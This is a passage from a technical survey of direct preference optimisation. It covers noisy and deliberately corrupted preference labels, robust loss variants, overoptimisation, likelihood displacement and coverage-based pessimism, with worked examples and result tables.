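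The theorem also sets the penalty at $1/n$ in an objective that divides each pair's loss by $n$, which is equivalent to a $\lambda$ of 1 per pair. Since a gradient weight is always below 1, the cap never applies, every noise term is zero, and R3M is the same as ordinary maximum likelihood. The bound therefore also holds for the standard method and gives no reason to prefer R3M.

The case for R3M has to rest on experiments. Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with R3M and with DPO on the original labels of two human datasets, and had Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet compare each trained model with the starting model on 800 prompts per dataset. R3M won 64.1% of comparisons on dialogue, against 59.9% for DPO, and 62.1% on summaries, against 57.7%. The judge could also declare ties. Wins minus losses were 3.9 percentage points higher for R3M than for DPO on dialogue but only 2.3 points higher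 on summaries, a small gain for samples of this size.

They also trained simulated robots using a reward model, under several kinds of label error. In the harshest test they flipped the pairs with the largest true reward gaps, about a quarter of the total. With ordinary training, one robot reached 9% of the return it achieved with the true reward, and with R3M it reached 21%. R3M more than doubled the return, but the robot still failed at its task. Limiting each pair's influence on training did not make up for so many errors on the pairs that should be clearest.

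### Weighting pairs by how well they fit

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst dataset within some distance of the one at hand. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, start from this idea and arrive at a loss called Dr. DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta'\log\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big].$$

The constant $\beta'$ is separate from DPO's $\beta$. In the gradient of the loss, each pair's DPO weight is multiplied by a factor, $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$, and divided by the average of that factor over the data. The factor is small when the policy contradicts the label. As $\beta'$ grows, the factor approaches 1 for every pair, and the loss approaches DPO's.

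Dr. DPO is better understood as a way of giving less weight to suspicious pairs than as preparation for the worst case, which is how Wu and colleagues describe it. Its formula selects the reweighting of the data that makes the recorded labels most probable. A true worst case would put extra weight on the pairs with the highest loss, and mislabelled pairs would be among the first to gain weight.

At the default $\beta' = 1$, the weight before normalisation is $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, which is the same for $m$ and $-m$. In the running example it is $0.731 \times 0.269 = 0.197$ whether the label is correct or reversed. The reversed label gets 0.37 times the weight of the correct one with $\beta' = 0.5$ and 1.65 times with $\beta' = 2$, compared with 2.7 times under DPO.

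The symmetry lets Dr. DPO tolerate random label flips without an estimate of the flip rate. At $\beta' = 1$, minimising the loss means maximising the average of $\sigma(m)$. If this average is $A$ on clean labels, random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ change it to $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)A$, because $\sigma(-m) = 1 - \sigma(m)$. The policy that is best on clean labels is therefore still best for any flip rate below one half. rDPO needs the flip rate in its loss to get a similar guarantee.

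The drawback is that the loss no longer measures how much better one response is. If 73% of clean labels favour a response, the policy can keep raising $0.731\,\sigma(m) + 0.269\,\sigma(-m)$ by increasing the margin without limit. At $\beta' = 2$ the margin does settle, but at twice DPO's value, so a true gap of 1 gives a margin of 2. In practice, training stops long before the margins grow that extreme. After training on data with 40% of labels flipped, Wu and colleagues measured a KL divergence from the reference policy of 7.96 for Dr. DPO and 8.32 for DPO.

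They tested the method on HH-RLHF with Pythia-2.8B. Preference accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the policy's implicit rewards agree with the recorded label.

| Labels flipped on purpose | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

Dr. DPO scores higher than DPO at every flip rate, but most of its lead is already present with no flipped labels. Raising the flip rate from 0% to 40% lowers DPO's score by 8.4 points and Dr. DPO's by 7.4. Wu and colleagues attribute the initial lead to errors already in the dataset. This is plausible, but Dr. DPO would also start ahead if it improved the training signal for other reasons.

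Their win rates are harder to interpret. With GPT-4 as the judge, Dr. DPO beat the dataset's preferred responses 56.7% of the time after training on the original labels and 61.7% after training with 40% of them flipped. Extra errors should not improve a model, so these win rates probably vary by several points from run to run. If so, Dr. DPO's 2.3-point lead over DPO on the original labels is weak evidence that it works better.

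### Preparing for the worst plausible preference

DPO-PRO, the method Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) present in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, optimises for a worst case in the preference labels only. It assumes that the prompts and responses are sound. For each pair of responses, it needs an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer the first. The estimate can come from several annotators' votes, repeated queries to a language model, or a reward model's scores.

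The true probability $p$ may then be anywhere in the range

$$(p-q)^2 \le \rho\, q(1-q),$$

where $\rho$ sets the degree of caution. The expected loss is linear in $p$, so the worst value is always at one end of the range. If the policy favours the first response, the worst value is $q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, and if it favours the second, the sign changes to plus. (Values outside 0 to 1 are cut off.) DPO-PRO trains on that value in place of $q$.

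This has the opposite effect to Dr. DPO because it weakens preferences. If $\rho = 0.1$ and 73.1% of judgements on a pair favour the better response, the worst case is 59.1%, so the margin settles at 0.37 instead of 1. If 20% of the labels are then flipped, only 63.9% favour the better response, and the policy learns no preference. The same happens for any pair where the share favouring one response is between roughly 35% and 65%.

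Most datasets have one label per pair, so $q$ is 0 or 1, the range has no width, and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest softening such labels to values such as 0.9 and 0.1, but this treats every pair as equally uncertain, and the result is close to conservative DPO with stronger smoothing.

The benchmark results are mixed. Kim and colleagues trained a model from Microsoft's Phi-3 family on UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, and treated a reward model's preferences as the true ones. They mixed in reversed preferences at rates of 30% and 60%. A language-model judge then compared each trained model's responses with the preferred ones in the data.

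| Preferences reversed | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO (three values of $\rho$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43.8% | 44.9% | 40.3–43.2% |
| 30% | 36.2% | 38.8% | 33.3–35.2% |
| 60% | 27.0% | 25.5% | 28.0–29.0% |

DPO-PRO wins only at 60% noise, where most of the preference labels are wrong. A method that learns less from such data will do less harm, so this is weak evidence of robustness. When the reward model scored the responses, DPO-PRO did best with no noise and at 60%, but at 30% it came last at all three settings.

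From a second experiment, Kim and colleagues conclude that ordinary DPO is better than the robust methods when the labels are good. The model had to write reward functions for deciding which mothers in a phone-based health programme should get a live call. With no added noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With 30% noise the order reversed, with DPO at 45.0%, Dr. DPO at 54.8% and DPO-PRO at 63.9%. The conclusion is plausible, but the size of the difference is doubtful, because DPO-PRO's win rate rose by almost 29 points when its data got worse and the whole dataset had only 190 prompts.

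### Which losses ignore gross errors?

A more demanding standard comes from classical robust statistics. The *influence function* measures how fast a policy's learned parameters move when a tiny share of flipped labels is added to clean training data. A loss is *redescending* if a flipped label's influence shrinks to zero as the error becomes more blatant, that is, as the margin under the wrong label goes to minus infinity.

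*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) applies this test to several losses. For a DPO-style loss, the result depends on the gradient weight at extreme negative margins. This weight tends to 1 for DPO and, at an assumed flip rate of 20%, to 0.8 for conservative DPO and 1.33 for rDPO. IPO does worst because the gradient of its squared loss grows without limit. In the paper's analysis, Dr. DPO also fails, and only the paper's own loss passes.

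That loss, Hölder-DPO, replaces the KL divergence implicit in DPO's likelihood with a divergence that is less sensitive to outliers. In the form they use for training, the loss for one pair is

$$-(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(m)^{\gamma} + \gamma\,\sigma(m)^{1+\gamma},$$

and differentiating it gives a gradient weight of $\gamma(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(m)^{\gamma}\,\sigma(-m)^2$. The factor $\sigma(m)^\gamma$ sends the weight to zero when the policy strongly contradicts the label, so Hölder-DPO does pass.

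But Dr. DPO's weight contains the same factor, with $1/\beta'$ in place of $\gamma$. The weight also divides by an average, but in this test that average is taken over clean data and stays positive, so it doesn't stop the influence of a blatant error from falling to zero. Dr. DPO is therefore also redescending by the definition that Fujisawa and colleagues use, and their conclusion about it appears to be wrong.

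The exact likelihood for random flips also meets the standard, although Chowdhury and colleagues chose rDPO instead. The table compares these losses on the running pair. Its last two columns give the margin that unlimited labels would produce for a true gap of 1. The weights for Dr. DPO are shown before normalisation.

| Loss | Weight if correct | Weight if reversed | Weight at extreme errors | Final margin, clean | Final margin, 20% flips |
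|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.269 | 0.731 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| R3M, $\lambda = 0.7$ | 0.269 | 0.700 | 0.7 | 1.06 | 0.57 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0 | no limit | no limit |
| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.232 | 0.232 | 0 | no limit | no limit |
| Exact likelihood, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 0.185 | 0.326 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.00 |

At its default setting of $\gamma = 2$, Hölder-DPO has the same symmetry as Dr. DPO and the same drawback, which is that nothing ties the margin to the true gap. With $\gamma = 1$, the loss is equivalent to the squared error of a probability forecast, and the margin converges to the same value as DPO's. Only the exact likelihood both ignores blatant errors and recovers the true margin, and it needs the right flip rate to do so. If the flip rate is set to 20% but the labels are clean, the learned margin is twice the true gap.

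Passing the test is not always good. Suppose a label is correct but the policy ranks the pair wrongly, with a margin of −3. DPO gives this pair a weight of 0.95, so the policy learns from its mistake, but Dr. DPO's weight before normalisation is 0.045 and Hölder-DPO's is 0.012. The test is also of little use for close pairs, where people probably make most of their mistakes, because it covers only errors that strongly contradict a well-trained policy's preferences.

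Still, Hölder-DPO did well in experiments. On OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, with 40% of training labels flipped, an eight-billion-parameter model from Mistral won 63.1% of comparisons when trained with Hölder-DPO, 60.6% with Dr. DPO, 58.0% with DPO and 57.4% with rDPO. The methods ranked in the same order on a 12-billion-parameter model.

### Finding the bad labels

Instead of quietly discounting bad labels during training, developers can try to identify them and then remove or reverse them. Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence has to be. If the flip rate is 20% and the policy's margins are right, the probability that a label is intact is

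$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)}.$$

At a margin of −1, the probability that the label is correct is 60%. Although the label contradicts the policy, it is still more likely to be a genuine minority judgement than a mistake. A mistake becomes more likely only when the margin is below −1.386, and at −3 the probability that the label is correct falls to 17%. If the flip rate is unknown, training can alternate between computing these probabilities and re-estimating the rate from their average.

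When two responses are equally good, a label preferring one of them is neither correct nor flipped. PLC-DPO, a method from 2026, treats each label as correct, flipped or a tie. This is sensible, because reversing the label on a tie would only replace one arbitrary preference with another.

Fujisawa and colleagues use Hölder-DPO itself to detect label errors. After training, they estimate the contamination rate from the values of $\sigma(m)$ over the dataset. If the estimate is 20%, they flag the 20% of pairs with the lowest $\sigma(m)$. The method takes little work to apply because it needs no clean validation data.

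On film reviews with deliberately flipped labels, the estimate was accurate up to a flip rate of 20% and then levelled off. At a true rate of 40%, the default $\gamma = 2$ gave an estimate of 24%, and 93% of the flagged pairs had been flipped. Raising $\gamma$ to 6 increased the estimate to 41% but lowered that share to 83%. A developer who doesn't know the true rate cannot tell which setting is right.

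Detection was nearly perfect on Golden HH, a cleaned-up dialogue dataset, but the task was easier because GPT-4 had written the winning responses. In a flipped pair, an ordinary response is marked as better than GPT-4's, and even a small model can learn to recognise the difference.

The method assumes that a wrong label has almost no probability under the true preferences, but honest disagreement violates this assumption. In a dataset with no label errors, where every pair has a true gap of 1 and the policy has learnt this exactly, about 27% of the labels still favour the worse response. For these values and $\gamma = 2$, the formula gives a contamination rate of 14%.

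The estimate of about 25% that Fujisawa and colleagues report for HH-RLHF probably includes more than label errors. When they inspected flagged pairs, they found that many came from harmful requests that a model should refuse, but both responses complied. Annotators had no good answer to choose, so their rankings were inconsistent. R3M, applied to the same dataset, gave positive noise terms to only 1.2% of pairs. The two figures differ because each method sets its own threshold for outliers.

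Removing the flagged pairs helped. DPO, the simpler loss, did better when trained on the cleaned HH-RLHF data than Hölder-DPO did on the original data. But filtering does not reliably help. Bukharin and colleagues tried a simpler version that trains with DPO, drops pairs below a margin threshold and trains again. On summaries it scored 62.6%, slightly above R3M. On dialogue it scored 55.1%, almost five points below plain DPO, despite using twice as much computation.

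### Deliberate corruption

Someone who falsifies labels on purpose will not spread the errors evenly, so corrections based on an average flip rate offer little protection. *Trimming* makes no assumption about the pattern. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) applies it to reward learning: if at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data is corrupt, look for the parameters and the subset of $(1-\varepsilon)n$ comparisons that together have the highest likelihood,

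$$\max_\theta\; \max_{|S| = (1-\varepsilon)n}\; \sum_{i\in S}\log P_\theta(\text{label}_i).$$

The same rule works for DPO if $\log\sigma(m)$ replaces the reward model's log-likelihood. Checking every subset of labels is infeasible, so a natural shortcut is to fit the model, keep the labels that fit best, refit on those, and repeat. Neither step can lower the likelihood if each finds its optimum, but the procedure can still get stuck in a bad solution, where the model has fitted false labels and discards the correct ones that contradict them.

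Trimming needs only an upper limit on the corrupt share, which is less information than rDPO needs, but that limit is still a guess. Trimming also removes labels that reflect honest disagreement. If every pair has a true gap of 1 and no labels are corrupted, trimming the worst-fitting 20% raises the final margin from 1 to 2.36. With 20% random flips, the same trimming gives 1.38, which is too high but closer to the true gap than DPO's 0.57, which is too low.

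No defence of this kind can remove the harm entirely. False labels that fit the model as well as honest ones survive the trimming, and if most labels on a topic are false, the honest ones look suspicious. Zhou and colleagues' bound for rDPO suggests that more data does not help either. Protecting the collection of labels, for instance by having trusted people check a random sample, provides information that no loss function can extract from the labels alone.

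### Error, difficulty or disagreement?

Suppose a pair has many labels and 63.9% of them favour the first response. The true gap may be 1 with a flip rate of 20%, or it may be 0.57 with no errors. Both explanations predict the same split of labels, so even unlimited data on that pair cannot distinguish them. Any method for finding the errors therefore needs an assumption from outside the data.

If flips are random, very clear pairs can provide the extra information. If annotators choose an obviously better response only 80% of the time, the flip rate is probably about 20%. This estimate requires knowing in advance which pairs are clear and assuming that difficult pairs have the same flip rate. R3M instead assumes that errors are few. Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO rely on the policy's current ranking, which is more trustworthy later in training and on common kinds of prompt.

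Hard but correct labels are most at risk on rare prompts. When a specialist spots a subtle error in a fluent medical answer, the resulting label contradicts what the policy has learnt from thousands of other pairs. The loss treats this label the same way as one from a careless click. Longer training on similar examples can correct the policy, but a redescending loss slows this by giving such examples almost no weight.

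Minority views are a different problem because the labels may contain no errors. Suppose 30% of annotators consistently prefer shorter answers. DPO settles at a margin of 0.85 in favour of the majority's choice, which at least reflects the split. At their default settings, Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO keep increasing the margin in the majority's favour. DPO-PRO with $\rho = 0.1$ stops at 0.22, which keeps it closer to the reference policy. However, it treats the disagreement as uncertainty and doesn't serve either group especially well.

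Fujisawa and colleagues accept that their method treats the majority opinion as the truth and the rest as noise. They think this is reasonable for reducing toxicity or following instructions, but inappropriate for matters of opinion. A general dialogue dataset contains all three, so the distinction is hard to apply. Zhang and colleagues' checks suggest that most conflicting labels are not mistakes, so a filter that removes them is likely to discard many legitimate labels.

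Collecting more than one label per pair and recording who gave each label would help. Careless annotators disagree with others at random, while annotators with different tastes disagree consistently, and the two can't be told apart from a single anonymous label per pair.

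## How can a model over-optimise when there is no reward model?

Even perfect labels cover only a tiny share of the responses a model can give. DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward is still an estimate from finite data and can be wrong for the remaining responses. Errors in that estimate affect the policy directly, because the policy is by construction optimal for its own implicit reward.

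### One comparison, three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The data contain a single comparison, in which A beats B. The DPO loss then depends only on how far the ratio of A's probability to B's has moved from its starting value of 1.25. The table shows three policies that raise this ratio to 8, with $\beta = 0.1$.

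| Policy | A | B | C | Margin | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B's loss goes to A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.186 | 0.605 | 0.24 |
| B's loss goes to C | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.4375 | 0.186 | 0.605 | 0.53 |
| A and B both lose to C | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.186 | 0.605 | 1.83 |

All three have the same loss, although the last one answers with C 91% of the time. Nobody has compared C with any other response, so the data can't show whether C is better than A or is gibberish, which would make the last one much worse.

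The KL divergence differs between the three policies, but DPO never computes it. The KL penalty enters only through the formula for the optimal policy, and each of these policies is optimal for some reward function that fits the comparison equally well. Those reward functions barely differ. The policy that gives C 10% of the time implies that people would choose C over A in 49% of comparisons, and the one that gives it 91% of the time implies 60%. At a small $\beta$, a modest error in the reward for an untested response is enough to make the policy give that response most of the time.

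Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, prove a general version of this result. If every prompt has at least one response missing from the data, and if the probabilities of the compared responses can change without affecting any comparison, the loss has infinitely many minima that put weight on unseen responses. The second condition always holds, although they consider it harder to meet, because multiplying the probabilities of all the compared responses to a prompt by the same factor leaves every ratio unchanged. DPO's loss may still have no minimum, because with only one label per pair its margins can grow without limit.

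The loss does not determine C's probability, which depends instead on how the network generalises. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. At a ratio of 8, the probabilities of A, B and C would be 0.83, 0.10 and 0.07, which is harmless. But a language model uses the same parameters for every response, so training on A and B also changes C's score.

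Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a small recurrent network that chose among three actions at each step. They trained it on three example sequences and then on one preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all gave substantial probability to sequences absent from the data. DPO's results varied between runs, and some runs kept much of the probability on the preferred sequence. A single preference is an extreme case, but this variation is expected if the loss does not determine which probabilities the model learns.

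### Quality against distance from the starting model

The same paper contains the first systematic study of overoptimisation in DPO and similar methods. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$. At four points during a single pass through the data, and again at the end, a version of GPT-4 judged the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts against the summaries in the dataset.

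For all three losses, the win rate first rises and then falls as the KL divergence from the reference policy grows. The runs with the weakest constraint typically did best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse. This decline starts within the first pass over the data, so repeated passes over the same examples, the usual cause of overfitting, cannot explain it.

To describe the hump, they borrowed a formula that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had fitted to RLHF with explicit reward models:

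$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

With positive $a$ and $b$, the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. However, a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support a hump of roughly this shape but not this formula in particular. The formula also cannot predict over-optimisation in advance, because $a$ and $b$ come from fitting it to finished runs.

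Model size mattered a lot. The 1B model moved furthest from the reference policy, and its win rate started to decline almost at once. The 6.9B model declined less, and hardly at all with IPO. Adding a length penalty changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased, so padding does not fully explain the decline.

IPO reached lower KL than DPO and SLiC at the same $\beta$, but the same $\beta$ sets a different target in each loss, which makes the comparison less informative. IPO's smaller decline is better evidence in its favour.

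### Newer and larger models

Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends for DPO and SLiC with Google's Gemma 2 2B on dialogue data, so the hump is not limited to Pythia or to summaries. They lacked the resources to test larger models.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained three newer models with seven or eight billion parameters and one with 34 billion on UltraFeedback. They report that, for every model, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped significantly. The paper proposes a rival method, PEPO, and training for several passes gives DPO more opportunity to fail than a single pass would. Still, the result makes it unlikely that scale alone solves the problem, at least up to 34 billion parameters.

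In a 2024 study at Cohere, *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues trained two Command R models, the larger with 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss with one pass over the data. When training made the gap between the probabilities of better and worse responses very large, the model's quality often fell, especially with DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps. None of these experiments used a model close in size to today's leading models.

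### When the preferred response loses probability too

In the last row of the table, A wins its comparison, but its probability still drops from 50% to 8%. This also happens in real training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the average log-probability of the winners falls along with the loss. The paper calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the winner, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

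In each run of their simplest experiment, they used DPO to train a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised the probabilities of "No" and "Never". Researchers had previously attributed such drops to long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity, but these occurred with one prompt and one token per answer.

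The cause is how a model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a vector, called the hidden embedding, and also has a vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden embedding. To raise the score of "No" relative to "Never", training moves the hidden embedding along the difference between their vectors, which also raises the score of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

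In a simplified example, each token vector has one coordinate, running from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives +1, which points towards agreement. "No", "Never" and "Yes" start with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and training to prefer "No" to "Never" moves only the hidden embedding. By the time "No" is 8 times as probable as "Never", the probability of "No" has fallen to 11% and that of "Yes" has risen to 88%.

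For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure that they call the CHES score. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the winner and the loser, the score is

$$\langle s_w, s_l\rangle - \|s_w\|^2,$$

and a higher value means a more similar pair. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more its winners lost probability, without exception, and in the groups with the lowest scores the winners gained. Counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the losses.

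Similar pairs are common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) links this to how developers build datasets such as UltraFeedback, where several language models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 picks the winner and loser. The paper finds displacement on test prompts as well as in training.

The practical danger is clearest in safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models answer unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and trained each model with DPO on its own responses. The share of prompts refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so the training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, and compliant answers became more likely.

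Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores (adjusted for length) raised refusal rates instead. Adding a loss term that directly rewards a high probability for the winner also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. The filter has to discard most of the data, though, because keeping much more than 15% of the pairs brought the problem back.

### How much of a fall is too much?

The winners' probability can fall while the model improves. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the winners before DPO, so the winners are roughly a sample of what that policy would write. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average log-ratio of the winners is then approximately $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, so under this approximation any change from the reference policy lowers it. In their experiments, quality first rose and then fell as the winners lost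 probability.

Shi and colleagues found the same in the Command R models, where quality was highest at intermediate winner probabilities. They call the failure at the extremes *likelihood over-optimisation*. Models that kept the winners highly probable did better on factual questions, while those whose winner probabilities fell somewhat gave more varied answers and won more comparisons on open-ended prompts. A proprietary reward model judged the comparisons, so the results depend on the accuracy of its scores.

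Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs, both computed from the ten most probable next tokens at each step.

One sign of over-optimisation is a fall in the entropy of these ten tokens, which measures how evenly probability is spread among them. Early in DPO training, the winner's tokens lose some of their lead over plausible alternatives, so entropy rises. If entropy later starts to fall, a few of the alternatives have become dominant, and people might not choose those tokens. For DPO and IPO, this turning point often coincided with the peak in quality.

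Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising even as quality fell, and the warning sign was a decline in the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens. This decline makes the model more likely to pick an improbable token and, for instance, switch language in the middle of an answer.

Both signs are easy to track because they need no labels or judge. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping when entropy drops below a threshold, but the evidence is mostly that the curves turn at similar times. Some tasks, such as picking a random number, also need a wide spread of tokens, so a threshold that suits one kind of prompt may not suit another.

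### A finite target for the margin

IPO, short for identity preference optimisation, tackles the part of the problem that involves the compared responses. When every label favours A over B, the implied reward gap is infinite and DPO's margin has no limit. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), therefore replace the reward in the RLHF objective with the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed comparison policy. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some force. The loss for a pair becomes

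$$\Big(\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The IPO loss is zero when the margin is ½ and rises on both sides, so training reduces a margin that goes above ½. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy stops shifting the odds between the two responses once they have changed by a factor of $e^5$, about 148. If a share $p$ of many labels favours one response, the margin settles at $p - \tfrac12$. In the running example, where $p$ is 73.1%, the margin is 0.23, compared with 1 for DPO.

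The fixed target has two drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) observes that it strengthens the signal from close pairs and weakens the signal from clear ones, because a pair with a true gap of 0.1 and a pair with a true gap of 3 have the same target of ½ if each has one label. The target is also relative to the reference policy, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can therefore reach zero loss with the loser still more probable than the winner. At $\beta = 0.1$, this happens if the reference policy makes the loser more than 148 times as probable as the winner, which is a small factor for long responses.

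IPO also leaves the probability of the unseen response unconstrained. In the three-response example, its loss at $\beta = 0.1$ is zero whenever A is about 186 times as probable as B, whether C has a probability of 10% or 90%. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that IPO limits the ratio of two probabilities without keeping either one near its reference value.

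A finite target helps indirectly, by limiting how long training keeps pushing the policy. In the one-coordinate example with "No", "Never" and "Yes", DPO pushes the probability of "Yes" towards 100%. IPO stops at 27% if $\beta = 1$, but only at 99.98% if $\beta = 0.1$. The target therefore has to be tight to help, but a tight target also limits what the policy can learn from good data.

In experiments, IPO over-optimised less than DPO on summaries, but Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too. Like IPO's loss, SLiC's hinge loss stops increasing the margin once it is large enough, yet SLiC over-optimised about as much as DPO. This may be because SLiC, unlike IPO, doesn't correct margins that become too large. Barla and colleagues note that losses of this type have no proven guarantee against overoptimisation. The losses that do have one also use pessimism, which assigns a low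 value to responses that the data cover poorly.

### Is early stopping enough?

If quality peaks partway through training, developers can try to stop at the peak. They normally choose the stopping point by the loss on held-out data, but this works badly for preference training. Barla and colleagues found that the DPO checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not have the best win rate, and that higher losses tended to go with better win rates. In the summary experiments, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit rewards had much relation to the win rate among models of the same size.

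The three-response example suggests why. Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so they also compare A with B. All three policies in the table have the same loss on these pairs, however often they answer with C. Evaluation loss measures how well a policy judges other models' responses, but the win rate depends on the responses it writes itself.

Developers can monitor the quality of responses during training by saving checkpoints, generating responses from each and having a judge compare them, as Rafailov and colleagues did. Early stopping is therefore possible, although Barla and colleagues rule it out on the grounds that developers cannot monitor quality. But the judge brings back a source of preference labels during training, which offline DPO was meant to avoid. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% also has a standard error of about 3 percentage points,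 so the choice between neighbouring checkpoints may be largely chance. Picking the best of many checkpoints also favours any that exploit the judge's biases.

Even a perfect judge can only choose among the policies that training passes through. In the one-coordinate example, the probability of "No" rises only from 50% to a peak of 51%, by which point "Yes" has risen from 10% to 16%. Stopping there avoids the collapse but gains almost nothing, even though a policy that gives "No" 80% of the time would fit the comparison better.

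## Which losses are proved to limit overoptimisation, and on what assumptions?

To do more than early stopping, a remedy has to change the policy that training leads to. A loss can do this through *pessimism*, which means assigning a low value to responses about which the data contain little information. Theorists of offline reinforcement learning have long used this rule to keep a learner away from untested actions. Two modified versions of DPO apply it and are proved to limit overoptimisation. One adds a term that raises the probability of the preferred responses, and the other replaces the logarithm in the implicit reward.

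### Measuring coverage

The proofs need a number for how well the data represent a policy's responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the *coverage coefficient*

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

on the assumption that the responses in the data come from the reference policy. The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy itself and larger for any other. *Single-policy coverage* is its value $C^{\pi^*}$ for one policy $\pi^*$ that the learner hopes to match. *All-policy coverage* is its largest value over every policy in the class, $\max_\pi C^\pi$.

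Suppose the reference policy gives A 50%, B 49.9% and C, a bad response, 0.1%. A dataset of 100 pairs has an 82% chance of containing no C. The policy that always answers A has a coefficient of $1/0.5 = 2$, and the policy that always answers C has one of $1/0.001 = 1{,}000$. All-policy coverage is therefore 1,000 if the class contains every distribution over the three responses. If the source of the pairs could never produce C, all-policy coverage would be infinite, but the coefficient for A would still be about 2.

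The KL divergence is much less sensitive than the coverage coefficient to how rare C is under the reference policy. A policy that gives C 10% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, has a KL divergence of 0.37 and a coverage coefficient of 11. If C had a reference probability of one in a million, the KL divergence would rise to only 1.06, but the coefficient would rise to about 10,000.

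### Why one well-covered policy is enough

Suppose a learned reward has a typical (root-mean-square) error of $\varepsilon$ on the responses in the data. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its average error on the responses of another policy $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon$. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's true average reward, $\hat J(\pi)$ for its average under the learned reward, and $\hat\pi$ for the learned policy. The suboptimality gap then splits into three parts:

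$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

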